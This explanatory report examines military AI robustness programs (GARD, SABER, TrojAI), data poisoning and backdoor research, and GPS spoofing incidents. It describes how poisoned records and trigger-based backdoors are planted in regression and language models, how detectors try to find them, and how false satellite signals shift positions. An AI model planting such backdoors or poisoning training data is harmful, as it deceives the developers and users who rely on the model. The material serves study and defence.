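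### The handover to the Pentagon's testers

In March 2024, Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, announced that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Turek said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defenses against both physical attacks and noise patterns that an attacker adds deliberately. His example of a physical attack was a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The CSET brief describes the reverse error, in which buses are mistaken for tanks.

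The CDAO kept attacks and natural disturbances in separate tools. Its list in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) included ART and Armory for adversarial attacks, and the Natural Robustness Toolkit for realistic changes to the data, which the toolkit generates from models of sensor behavior. Kitware, the software company that develops the toolkit, describes it in *CDAO JATIC* as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible testing programs for the whole department. JATIC also includes HEART, a selection of tools from ART.

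This arrangement covers what GARD left out. A team testing a system like Elendil can check it for glare with one program and for paint with another. Separate tools also make technical sense because simulating a sensor in bad light and searching for the most harmful pattern require different calculations. But the team gets two sets of results, and someone has to compare them to notice that a defense against paint has made the system worse in fog.

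The Pentagon's checklists are more likely to combine accidents and attacks. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a guide to responsible AI, includes a single question on whether testers have checked the system against both natural and adversarial perturbations. The same question pairs gradual changes in data with data poisoning, and human error with malicious use.

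The CDAO also planned to monitor systems after deployment. Its *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) lists gradual data drift and adversaries who adapt to a system's weaknesses together among the reasons. Grouping them is sensible at this stage because the people monitoring a system may notice a fall in accuracy long before they know the cause.

Other advice to the military kept the categories apart. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a chapter of a 2023 National Academies report on testing for the Air Force, distinguished between threats from adversarial AI and the risks of deploying AI in an operational environment. The Pentagon and its advisers therefore had no single way of classifying these failures, and GARD's exclusion of noise didn't become a general rule.

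### SABER and attacks on the battlefield

DARPA returned to the subject of adversarial attacks in March 2025, when it invited proposals in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* for an "AI red team", a group that plays the enemy in tests of military systems. Most earlier experiments had given the attacker full access to the model and complete control over its input. DARPA wanted to know which attacks would still work on a battlefield, where the attacker has neither.

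The program was planned to last two years and include two series of tests. In the first, the red team would try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it would try to make small helicopter-like drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team could break into computers, interfere with sensors, print patches or poison training data, as long as the attack worked through the AI. It could steal a model's weights to design a better patch, but it couldn't take direct control of the vehicle's steering.

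On its *SABER* program page, DARPA said it was concentrating on adversaries because researchers had already done significant work on natural failures, such as those that occur when the surroundings change, while nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. This seems to contradict Toner and Acharya's finding that adversarial examples dominated research on robustness. Both accounts can be right, because most attack experiments took place on computers or under carefully controlled conditions.

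The main measure of success again leaves out ordinary failures. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, presented the formula to potential applicants. As Bastian (2025) explained in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the effectiveness R of the red team depends on the damage, time and cost of an attack. With D as the symbol for damage, the formula is

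R = 1 / (θ₁D + θ₂T + θ₃C)

For the ground vehicle, D is the average speed under attack divided by the average speed without one, so a lower D means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three weights θ add up to 1.

Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 kilometers an hour to 6, so D is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. A much worse vehicle might reach only 5 kilometers an hour because it keeps stopping for tall grass. If the same attack slows it to 3, D is still 0.6 and R is still 2. The effect of the grass cancels out, just as ordinary errors do in a perfect DFOM.

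The final goal in each series is to raise R by 40 percent, to 2.8 in this example. The red team could achieve this without slowing the vehicle further, by making its attacks cheaper and quicker to prepare. That result would be useful information about an enemy's options, but it wouldn't measure the vehicle's reliability.

The plans for SABER treat natural conditions mostly as obstacles for the attacker. DARPA pointed out that a patch used outdoors has to work despite weather, changing light, glare and the angle of the camera. Glare caused an accident in the drone example, but here it can make an attack fail. DARPA suggested that the red team might print patches on glare-resistant material.

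DARPA also acknowledged that models are prone to "natural and deliberately induced errors that could be exploited". The red team could therefore look for an ordinary weakness and arrange for the vehicle to encounter it, as the insurgents do when they park an unpainted bus where a drone will misread it. The weakness would count in the test because an adversary used it. If the vehicle encountered the same difficulty without the red team's involvement, the failure would only lower its normal speed.

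In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". Making the tested systems more robust was out of scope, although the red team would share feedback with the people who ran them. SABER also excludes generative models, such as chatbots, and focuses on models that classify data or detect objects.

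Outsiders may not learn much from SABER's results. GARD's researchers released their tools publicly because Draper believed openness would improve defenses, as it had improved cryptography. SABER involves secret information, and its researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. Secrecy is easier to justify for attacks on military drones, but it could also hide ordinary faults found during the tests that civilian makers of similar vehicles would benefit from knowing about.

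### Assured Autonomy and the question of money

DARPA was already funding work on unintended failures when it started GARD. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported the launch of Assured Autonomy, a program for machines that learn and act in the physical world, such as self-driving vehicles. In *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA described the program's goal as continually assuring that these machines are safe and work correctly. Older safety methods test a machine before use and depend on it not changing afterwards, so they are poorly suited to machines that keep learning.

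The program's main concern was that machine learning is unpredictable. DARPA (2020) reported that these systems lacked the mathematics needed to guarantee correct behavior, which was limiting their use in defense. This is a problem even without an attacker. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Proposers Day Program Brief* gives the example of a car's electronic brake. Engineers can assure its safety when a person presses the pedal, but not when a trained neural network decides that the car is about to hit something.

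Researchers in the program used mathematical proofs when designing a system and monitored it while it was running. *Assured Learning*, from the contractor Galois, described work on testing safety and on detecting or correcting anomalies in a machine's surroundings. Such a monitor might detect that a picture of a roof is unlike anything in the training data and switch the drone to a safer mode. It could do this without identifying whether glare or paint was the cause, although an attacker could try to paint a pattern that the monitor would also classify as normal.

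In the same brief, DARPA wrote that it wanted to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments". Its safety program therefore allowed for adversaries, while GARD, its program on attacks, excluded noise. This is reasonable if safety means that a machine should avoid causing harm for any reason. Because DARPA also had the safety program, GARD's narrow scope did less damage than it would have as the agency's only program on robustness.

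The two programs still had different managers, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, listed them separately, in *GARD* and *Assured Autonomy* (2022). Each program also released its own tools on its own website, and the safety program's was called the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. A team that wanted to know whether a defense against adversarial patches would invalidate a safety guarantee would have had to combine the two sets of tools itself.

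The available figures don't show whether research on attacks or on accidents received more money. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, when the program was over. A request for a program's last year reveals little about its total cost, and DARPA's public descriptions of Assured Autonomy give no comparable amount. DARPA had invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 under its broader AI Next campaign, so $10 million was a small part of its AI spending. GARD may have drawn researchers towards attacks, but these figures can't show that it took money from work on accidents.

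The clearest gap was in research on attacks and accidents together, which did not fit neatly into either GARD or the National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems. A researcher who wanted to find out whether glare and paint cause errors through the same weakness might have argued that the project belonged under GARD's first objective, since DARPA asked for the main factors that make models vulnerable. But the proposal would have had to present glare as a way to understand attacks, because the program did not measure reductions in accidents.

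## Poisoned data and bad data in official guidance

DARPA divided its research between attacks and accidents, but an organization that trains a model on other people's data may find deliberate tampering and careless errors in the same file. The guide *AI Data Security* (2025) covers both. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it mainly for organizations that use AI in daily operations, including defense contractors and government departments.

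The agencies consider deliberately poisoned data, data that are wrong by mistake, and data drift, which is a gradual change in what the data look like. If a bus company slowly replaces its red buses with white ones, a classifier trained on photographs of the red ones may become less accurate, even though all those photographs were labeled correctly.

The guide's headings don't clearly separate these problems. The chapter on "maliciously modified data" also covers missing documentation, statistical bias and accidental duplicates, none of which requires malice. But its passage on inaccurate information is about falsehoods inserted on purpose.

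| Problem | Main protections the agencies prescribe |
|---|---|
| Deliberately poisoned data | Filter out unusual records, secure the training process, add clean data, combine several models |
| Data that are wrong by mistake | Check the documentation, remove duplicates, audit for bias |
| Data drift | Monitor inputs and outputs, retrain on recent data, correct errors, combine several models |

The agencies also recommend some protections for all data, including cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A digital signature ties the file to whoever holds a secret key, so a forger can't just compute a new code to match, as they could with a checksum.

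Hashes work well against what the agencies call split-view poisoning. Some large image collections, such as LAION-2B, are lists that point to pictures on other people's websites. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a collection to poison it for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. If the list includes a hash of each original picture, a developer can discard any picture that no longer matches, whether the new owner changed it to poison the data or just to redesign the site.

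A hash is less useful if the data were already wrong when somebody hashed them. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert a falsehood just before the copy and leave editors no time to remove it. A matching hash would then show only that the copy, including the falsehood, hadn't changed. The agencies suggest copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for editors to review them. Editors could also find honest mistakes during the review.

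Retraining on recent data is a standard remedy for drift, but it also gives an attacker regular opportunities to add poisoned data. The agencies partly address this risk by asking organizations to check new data as strictly as the original training data.

### From general damage to a hidden trigger

The simplest poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. Suppose a model predicts a drug dose y from one measurement x, both scaled from 0 to 1, using the line y = wx. Training chooses the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

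w = Σxy / Σx²

In 92 correct records, x and y are both 0.3, so w is 1. Suppose a careless clerk adds eight similar patients and leaves their doses at zero. The formula gives 8.28/9.00, so w falls to 0.92 and the model's doses fall by 8 percent. Suppose a saboteur instead adds eight records with zero doses and sets x to 1 in each. The formula gives 8.28/16.28, or about 0.51, so the doses fall by almost half. The saboteur does six times as much damage with the same number of bad records, because squaring x gives extreme records more influence.

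Real models use many measurements, so an attacker needs a computer to find the most damaging records. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) described the search in *Manipulating Machine Learning* as one optimization problem inside another:

choose P to maximize W(θ), where θ minimizes L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here D is the clean training data, P is the poison, θ is the numbers the model learns, L is the loss that training minimizes, and W is the model's error on separate clean data. The attacker trains the model on D and P together, shifts the poisoned records slightly in the direction that increases W, and repeats.

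Jagielski and colleagues tested this on 5,700 patient records used to predict doses of Warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic data, other medicines and personal details. With poison in 8 percent of the training data, the predicted dose changed by about 75 percent for half of the patients. A change of that size would turn the median dose of 30 milligrams a week into about 52 or 8. With 20 percent poison, the doses predicted by one type of model changed by about 359 percent for a tenth of the patients. The experiment used stored records, and no patient took the wrong dose. The Microsoft and Harvard failure list cites it as an example of poisoning.

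In the most damaging attack, the attacker knew the training data. But poison designed on a substitute dataset usually worked about as well. In some tests, so did a much faster attack that needed little knowledge of the model.

Jagielski and colleagues also found that protection against ordinary errors can fail against poisoned data. Statisticians have long limited the effect of noise and outliers with methods such as Huber regression, which gives less weight to records far from the model's predictions. In one comparison, a poisoned model's error was more than three times as large with Huber regression as with no defense. Poisoned records can resemble the rest of the data, and enough of them may make the correct records look like outliers.

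Their own defense, TRIM, fits a model, sets aside the records that fit worst, and repeats this until the result settles. It kept the error within 1 percent of the error of a model trained on clean data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested the Warfarin data again with only 2 percent poisoned and found that a related defense, iTrim, significantly reduced the number of patients with unacceptable doses. Neither method depends on the motive behind a bad record, so both should also remove many typing errors. They might also remove correct records of patients who need unusual doses.

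A more selective attacker wants the model to make specific mistakes and otherwise perform normally. In the CSET policy brief *Poison in the Well*, Lohn (2021) gives the example of a data collector who works for a foreign intelligence agency and renames a picture of a fighter jet "passenger jet". A model trained on enough such pictures may mistake real fighters for passenger jets.

A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small sticker, to some training examples and pairs it with the output they want. Because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, it reliably predicts that output, and the model learns to rely on it. The model still passes its tests because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger.

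In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears in its input. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments).

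The researchers then gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of more than 50 a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents weren't enough. In the largest model, the poison was a tiny share of the training text:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens / 260 billion tokens ≈ 0.00016%

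The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The researchers also gave existing models extra training on examples that taught them to answer harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly reduced the attack's success.

These results, published five months after the agencies' guide, weaken one of its recommendations. The agencies suggest adding clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison, provided there isn't much of it. This works well for the clerk's mistake in the dosage example, where ten times as many correct records would reduce the error from 8 percent to about 1 percent. It would also reduce the saboteur's damage from 49 percent to about 9. But it seems to do little against a backdoor, probably because the clean documents don't contain the trigger and so can't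 teach the model a different response to it.

Clean data may help more if it comes after the poisoned data. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give models before release. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a more complex behavior might require more poisoned documents.

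### Telling sabotage from carelessness

The agencies consider it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning. Their rule of thumb is that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable way to decide what to examine first, but the speed of a change is weak evidence of its cause. One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data supplier switching from miles to kilometers, would change the numbers overnight. An attacker can also add poison gradually, and a backdoor may not change the measured performance until somebody uses the trigger.

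The training files may not settle the question either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambiguous kind of backdoor in which the attacker leaves the pictures unaltered and mislabels only those with some natural feature, such as a red car. Red buses labeled as trucks would be just as ambiguous as the mislabeled buses in the drone example.

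Other kinds of poison are stronger evidence of intent. Lohn describes an experiment called "poison frogs", in which researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs and kept every label correct. The trained model then mistook planes for frogs. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong, but if an investigator found the pixel changes, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. Crude poison is therefore easier to find but is weaker evidence of intent. The gibberish documents fall between the two as evidence, because a software fault that added garbage after the same phrase on 250 web pages would probably teach a model the same behavior.

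Sometimes investigators have only the finished model, because its supplier hasn't shared the training data. TrojAI, a program that began in 2020 at IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, mainly addressed this problem. DARPA's GARD program had covered poisoning as one of several kinds of attack, but TrojAI concentrated on backdoors, which it called trojans. NIST and other testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify the ones that had them. Reese and colleagues wrote the program's final report.

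The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a particular wrong answer. If it finds one, that change may be the attacker's trigger.

This search resembles the one for adversarial examples, so it can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it has a backdoor or was trained badly. The testers tried to limit this confusion by making their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Even so, in most of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' best programs wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean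 models. Models from less careful developers would probably cause more false alarms.

Clean models that the programs flagged as poisoned had often received stronger adversarial training than the others. Adversarial training, a defense against altered inputs, may therefore make a model look poisoned. But the pattern didn't appear in every round, and Reese and colleagues didn't establish its cause.

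They also compared planted triggers with natural weaknesses. Using models that recognize traffic signs, they searched for small patches that would cause mistakes when placed on a sign. Clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, except that some of the patches found for poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. No other small patch worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost always. Reese and colleagues concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

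An unusually reliable trigger is therefore some evidence of sabotage, but an attacker can plant a less reliable one. The testers had 12 spare language models whose triggers worked less often than the program's rules required. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official models did much worse on these, and the worst did little better than guessing. But in an earlier round with smaller models that answered questions, less reliable triggers were almost as easy to detect as reliable ones. Reese and colleagues call backdoors in today's largest language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are too many possible triggers to search.

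An enemy can also exploit an accidental weakness without touching the training data. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a program that sorts aerial photographs learns to associate soccer fields with schools, because few military bases in its training data had soccer fields. An enemy who discovers this could build a soccer field on a base to disguise it. This would be a deliberate attack on a weakness caused by carelessly chosen data, so an investigator who found no poisoned data would be wrong to conclude that there had been no attack.

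An organization can try to remove a suspected backdoor without knowing whether it is real, for example by retraining the model or deleting some of its connections. A clean model loses some accuracy this way with no benefit, and Reese and colleagues warn that part of a real backdoor may remain.

### What provenance records can show

Data provenance records show where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The agencies recommend a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones, with a signature from whoever makes each change. If the label on a bus changes from "bus" to "truck", the record should show which account changed it and what the label was before.

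The pattern of errors can provide useful circumstantial evidence. An investigator could check whether the wrong labels all came from one account, whether the account's user made similar mistakes on other vehicles, and whether the mistakes began after a change in the instructions. Errors limited to one account and one bus route are more suspicious than errors spread across twenty tired contractors, which suggest carelessness.

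But the records can't show what the person intended, or even that the account's owner was the one using it. They also begin only when somebody first enters the data, so if the contractor supplied wrong labels from the start, the database will preserve them with a valid signature. The agencies make a related point about content credentials, which are signed information attached to a picture or video about its origin and edits. These credentials can help people judge whether a picture is authentic, but they can't by themselves establish that what it shows is true.

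Pages collected from across the web may have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest that developers use a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. This would also remove some isolated mistakes, but not those that websites have copied from each other. The agencies advise organizations not to use such data for now if they can't check it properly.

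### Hostile action or a data problem

Lohn treats poisoning mainly as hostile action. *Poison in the Well* compares shared datasets, models and programming tools to a public well, and warns of spies, hackers and disgruntled insiders. Its precedents are cyber operations such as the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers used a software supplier to reach American companies and government agencies. Several of its recommendations make sense only if there is an enemy, such as having government teams practice attacks and having countries discuss which shared resources should be off-limits.

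Yet the brief opens with Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in a free encryption tool that left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites vulnerable to attackers in 2014. Lohn also recommends public grants for basic maintenance of machine learning resources and a trusted source for the most important ones, which would help against both mistakes and sabotage.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), instead examines how problems with data can cause autonomous weapons to fail in ways that are inevitable but impossible to predict. The report lists war's "adversarial nature", along with its harshness and complexity, among the obstacles to collecting good data. When UNIDIR released the report, it quoted Holland Michel's description of these failures as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines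 could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* presented the subject as "data error".

An earlier UNIDIR primer, *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), took a similar approach. It follows military data from creation and collection to organization and use, and discusses threats to the data's integrity in adversarial environments as part of that chain.

More recent security writing also covers cases where the motive is unclear. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) warned that the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, puts manipulated content into places such as Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it. This is data poisoning if the network's operators want to influence models. If they only want to mislead human readers, the falsehood is still deliberate but its effect on a model is an accident, and the developer receives the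 same text either way.

INSS also cites the Warfarin research as evidence that "small, targeted changes" can misdirect medical models. But Jagielski and colleagues designed their attacks to raise errors across all patients, and left attacks on particular patients for future work. A hospital should see general damage in a routine accuracy test, but might not see the effect of a change aimed at a few patients.

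Treating poisoning as a data problem lets engineers start repairs before anyone knows the motive, but it may end the investigation too soon. A careless contractor may need only clearer instructions and a second person to check the labels. But if the contractor was an infiltrator, everything that person labeled is suspect, including files that pass every test.

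## Satellite-navigation spoofing and battlefield decoys

A false satellite signal works within seconds, whereas poisoned data can stay hidden in a model for months before doing harm. The false signal can also mislead ships and aircraft the sender was not targeting.

### How a false signal shifts a position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver compares that time with its own clock and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. Its clock isn't accurate enough for this, so the receiver treats the clock's error as another unknown. For each satellite i, it measures

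ρᵢ = ‖x − sᵢ‖ + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. The receiver must solve for three position coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

A spoofer transmits imitations of these signals with altered timing. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond. To shift a computed position 5 kilometers east, the spoofer makes the signal from a satellite low in the eastern sky arrive about 17 microseconds early, and the signal from one low in the west about 17 microseconds late. Delaying every signal equally would change b but not the position.

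If one ground transmitter sends all the imitation signals, they travel the same path to any given receiver, so the length of that path is also included in b. Every receiver that accepts the signals therefore computes the same false position, wherever it really is.

A spoofed receiver keeps producing positions that look normal, so the autopilot keeps using them, whereas a jammed receiver loses its position and can report the loss.

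Suppose a drone is flying east at 180 kilometers an hour, and a spoofer holds its computed position at a point 10 kilometers north of the planned route. A simple autopilot turns south to correct the error. Because the computed position never changes, the autopilot keeps correcting, and ten minutes later the drone may be 30 kilometers away in a direction that neither the operator nor the spoofer chose.

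Many drones also carry inertial sensors, which estimate movement by adding up accelerations. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at² after time t, so an error of 0.01 meters per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by about 1.8 kilometers after ten minutes. Designers therefore use satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate. The software could still reject a sudden jump of 10 kilometers, but a spoofer who starts near the true position and shifts the false position slowly may stay within the error the software allows.

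### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

Starting in March 2026, Ukrainian drones headed for targets in Russia came down in Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists the main incidents. One drone struck a smokestack at an Estonian power plant. On May 7, two entered Latvia, and at least one hit an empty oil tank in Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometers from the Russian border. Latvia's defense minister and prime minister resigned within days.

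Both drones in the Rēzekne strike hit the same point, according to Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' center for unmanned systems. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) reports that he took this as a sign that their programming included AI. The technology news site Resilience Media reported that experts thought the AI could have been trained to target critical infrastructure. Kairišs told the site that a lost drone can't tell a forest on the Russian side of the border from one on the Latvian side.

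If that explanation is right, the image recognition may have worked correctly. The drones were searching for oil tanks and found them in the wrong country. Training the model on more pictures of oil tanks wouldn't help. A rule against striking outside Russia would help only if the drone could check its location without relying on the false signal.

The evidence for AI is weak. Two drones with the same programmed destination and the same navigation error could also reach the same point without AI, although it would be a remarkable coincidence if that point were an oil depot. It also isn't certain that both drones hit the depot. An early statement, the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, reported debris there and a continuing search for the second crash site.

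In the same statement, the ministry said that it couldn't yet confirm the drones' origin but that Russia was responsible, because Russian electronic warfare can alter the course of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones from their targets. Few people would doubt that Russia wanted the drones to miss, but his statement could also mean that Russia wanted them to reach Latvia.

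Estonia spent about four months investigating an earlier crash, in which a drone came down in a field in Tartu County in August 2025. Investigators had the wreckage, traces of explosives and residents' recordings of the sound. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, they concluded that the drone was Ukrainian and found no sign that anyone had targeted Estonia, but they couldn't determine whose actions had brought it there. Prosecutors closed the case because further evidence would have required Russia's cooperation.

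Other officials have been quicker to assign a cause. When allied jets shot down a drone over Latvia in August 2026, the Latvian National Armed Forces blamed Russian electronic warfare in *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter jets in Latvian airspace* (2026). That explanation is plausible because such interference is common, but the Estonian case suggests that even months of forensic work may not confirm it.

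Legal labels can be misleading too. After a Romanian jet shot down a drone over Estonia on May 19, Estonia's Internal Security Service opened a criminal investigation into "an attack against air traffic safety", according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The phrase is the name of the offense under investigation and doesn't mean Estonia had concluded that anyone attacked it.

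### Interference that harms somebody else

The Baltic crashes fit poorly into either "accident" or "attack". The interference was almost certainly deliberate. Ralf Ziebold of the German Aerospace Center, quoted in Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército's *Varios drones ucranianos impactaron en tres estados bálticos*, said its aim was to avoid being hit by drones and other weapons that use satellite navigation. But the damage in Latvia may have been unintended. Recording the strike as an accident would leave out the interference, but recording it as an attack on Latvia would assume an intention that nobody has established. An accurate record would describe the interference as deliberate and any intent to harm Latvia as unknown.

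The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considers the crossings a side effect of Russia's defenses, and notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched towards northwestern Russia have strayed. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media denies that the crossings are "mere accidents" and describes a Russian strategy against Europe. The small number of stray drones is evidence against a large campaign, but Russia could still have steered a few on purpose.

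Navigation logs recovered from the wreckage might help distinguish area defense from deliberate steering. A spoofer protecting a refinery can broadcast one false position to every drone in range without knowing where any of them are. Steering a drone into a particular oil tank requires tracking the drone and continually adjusting the signal. A log in which the position freezes would therefore suggest area defense, while one in which it shifts smoothly would raise more suspicion of steering. Neither log would show whether the operators knew their signals were sending drones into Latvia and didn't care.

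The US mishap instruction's exemption for direct enemy action would be especially hard to apply to spoofing, because the sender of the signal may not be the victim's enemy.

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 also flew into a conflict in which it had no part. The Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny in Russia on December 25, 2024, with 67 people on board. Azerbaijan's transport ministry, cited in Orda.kz's *Azerbaijan's Digital Development and Transport Ministry Comments on Crashed Embraer 190 Investigation*, said the aircraft lost its GPS signals over Russia, including over Grozny airport. A loss of signal suggests jamming rather than spoofing. Poor weather prevented a second landing approach, and the captain decided to return to Baku. The aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

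Kazakhstan's interim report found that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, but that it was impossible to establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The missile therefore did the main damage, and it isn't clear how much the lost GPS signals contributed. The Times of Central Asia reported that specialists had finished analyzing the aircraft's GPS units and that investigators were reviewing the results. In March 2026, The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* still described the final conclusions as months away.

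The two governments' descriptions gradually converged. Days after the crash, President Putin apologized for a "tragic incident" and said Russian air defenses had been repelling Ukrainian drones at the time (Fortune, 2024). Azerbaijan's President Aliyev blamed "external physical and technical interference". By October 2025, according to the news site The Insider, Putin also cited a "technical malfunction" of the air defense system. Russia closed its criminal case two months later without holding anyone accountable. In April 2026, the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), from Azerbaijan's ministry, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system".

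The joint statement's phrase, "unintended operation", suggests that the machine was at fault and fired when nobody wanted it to. A crew that fired on purpose at what they thought was a drone would have intended the operation but not the target. The Pentagon's term, "unintended engagement", covers both cases. There is no public evidence that AI chose the target.

### Two ship accidents

Two shipping accidents in 2025 raise the same problem of evidence, although AI is not publicly known to have played a part in either. On May 10, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on its way from Sudan. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reported that the ship's tracking data had jumped around beforehand, at one point placing it about 80 kilometers inland. Pole Star Global, a maritime data company, concluded that fake signals had misled the crew. Schuler's *Pole Star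 Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025) called this "GPS jamming", although sending fake signals is spoofing.

These findings come from private analysts, and they are stronger evidence that interference occurred than that it caused the grounding. The analysts used data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions to each other. An AIS track shows the position a ship transmitted, but not whether its officers steered by it. The officers would probably notice a jump of 80 kilometers onto dry land. An error of a few hundred meters would be more dangerous near a reef and much harder to find in the data afterwards. It's also unclear who sent the signals or whom they were meant to mislead.

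On June 17, during the fighting between Iran and Israel, the tanker Front Eagle turned sharply right in the Gulf of Oman and collided with another tanker, the Adalynn. Both caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reported active interference with GPS in the area at the time, and Lloyd's List reported some interference with Front Eagle's AIS.

Officials and the owner of one ship nevertheless described the collision as an accident. The UAE energy ministry said one of the ships had probably made a navigational misjudgement, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Frontline, which owns Front Eagle, called the collision a "navigational incident" unrelated to the conflict. FreightWaves' *'Dark fleet' tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz* reports that a British maritime monitor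 found no evidence that hostile activity had caused it.

These statements are compatible with interference, because false information can lead an officer to misjudge a course, but interference in the area doesn't prove that it caused the turn. *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, explains that a spoofed ship broadcasts its false position over AIS, so the error appears on other ships' charts. An officer whose receiver works may therefore turn to avoid a ship that isn't there.

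The shipping association BIMCO warns that attackers have placed fake AIS echoes near a ship's course to make it turn or change speed, and advises crews to prioritize what they see by eye and on radar. That advice works equally well when a receiver is broken. When the GPS on the ship Rosco Poplar malfunctioned near the Great Barrier Reef, a traffic operator dismissed the resulting grounding alert as an error, so the crew received no timely warning, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*.

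### Hiding targets from image recognition

Decoys and camouflage mislead a system's camera without altering its position data. In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tires laid over the wings of Russian bombers. One suggested explanation was that the tires were meant to confuse missiles that recognize aircraft by comparing images.

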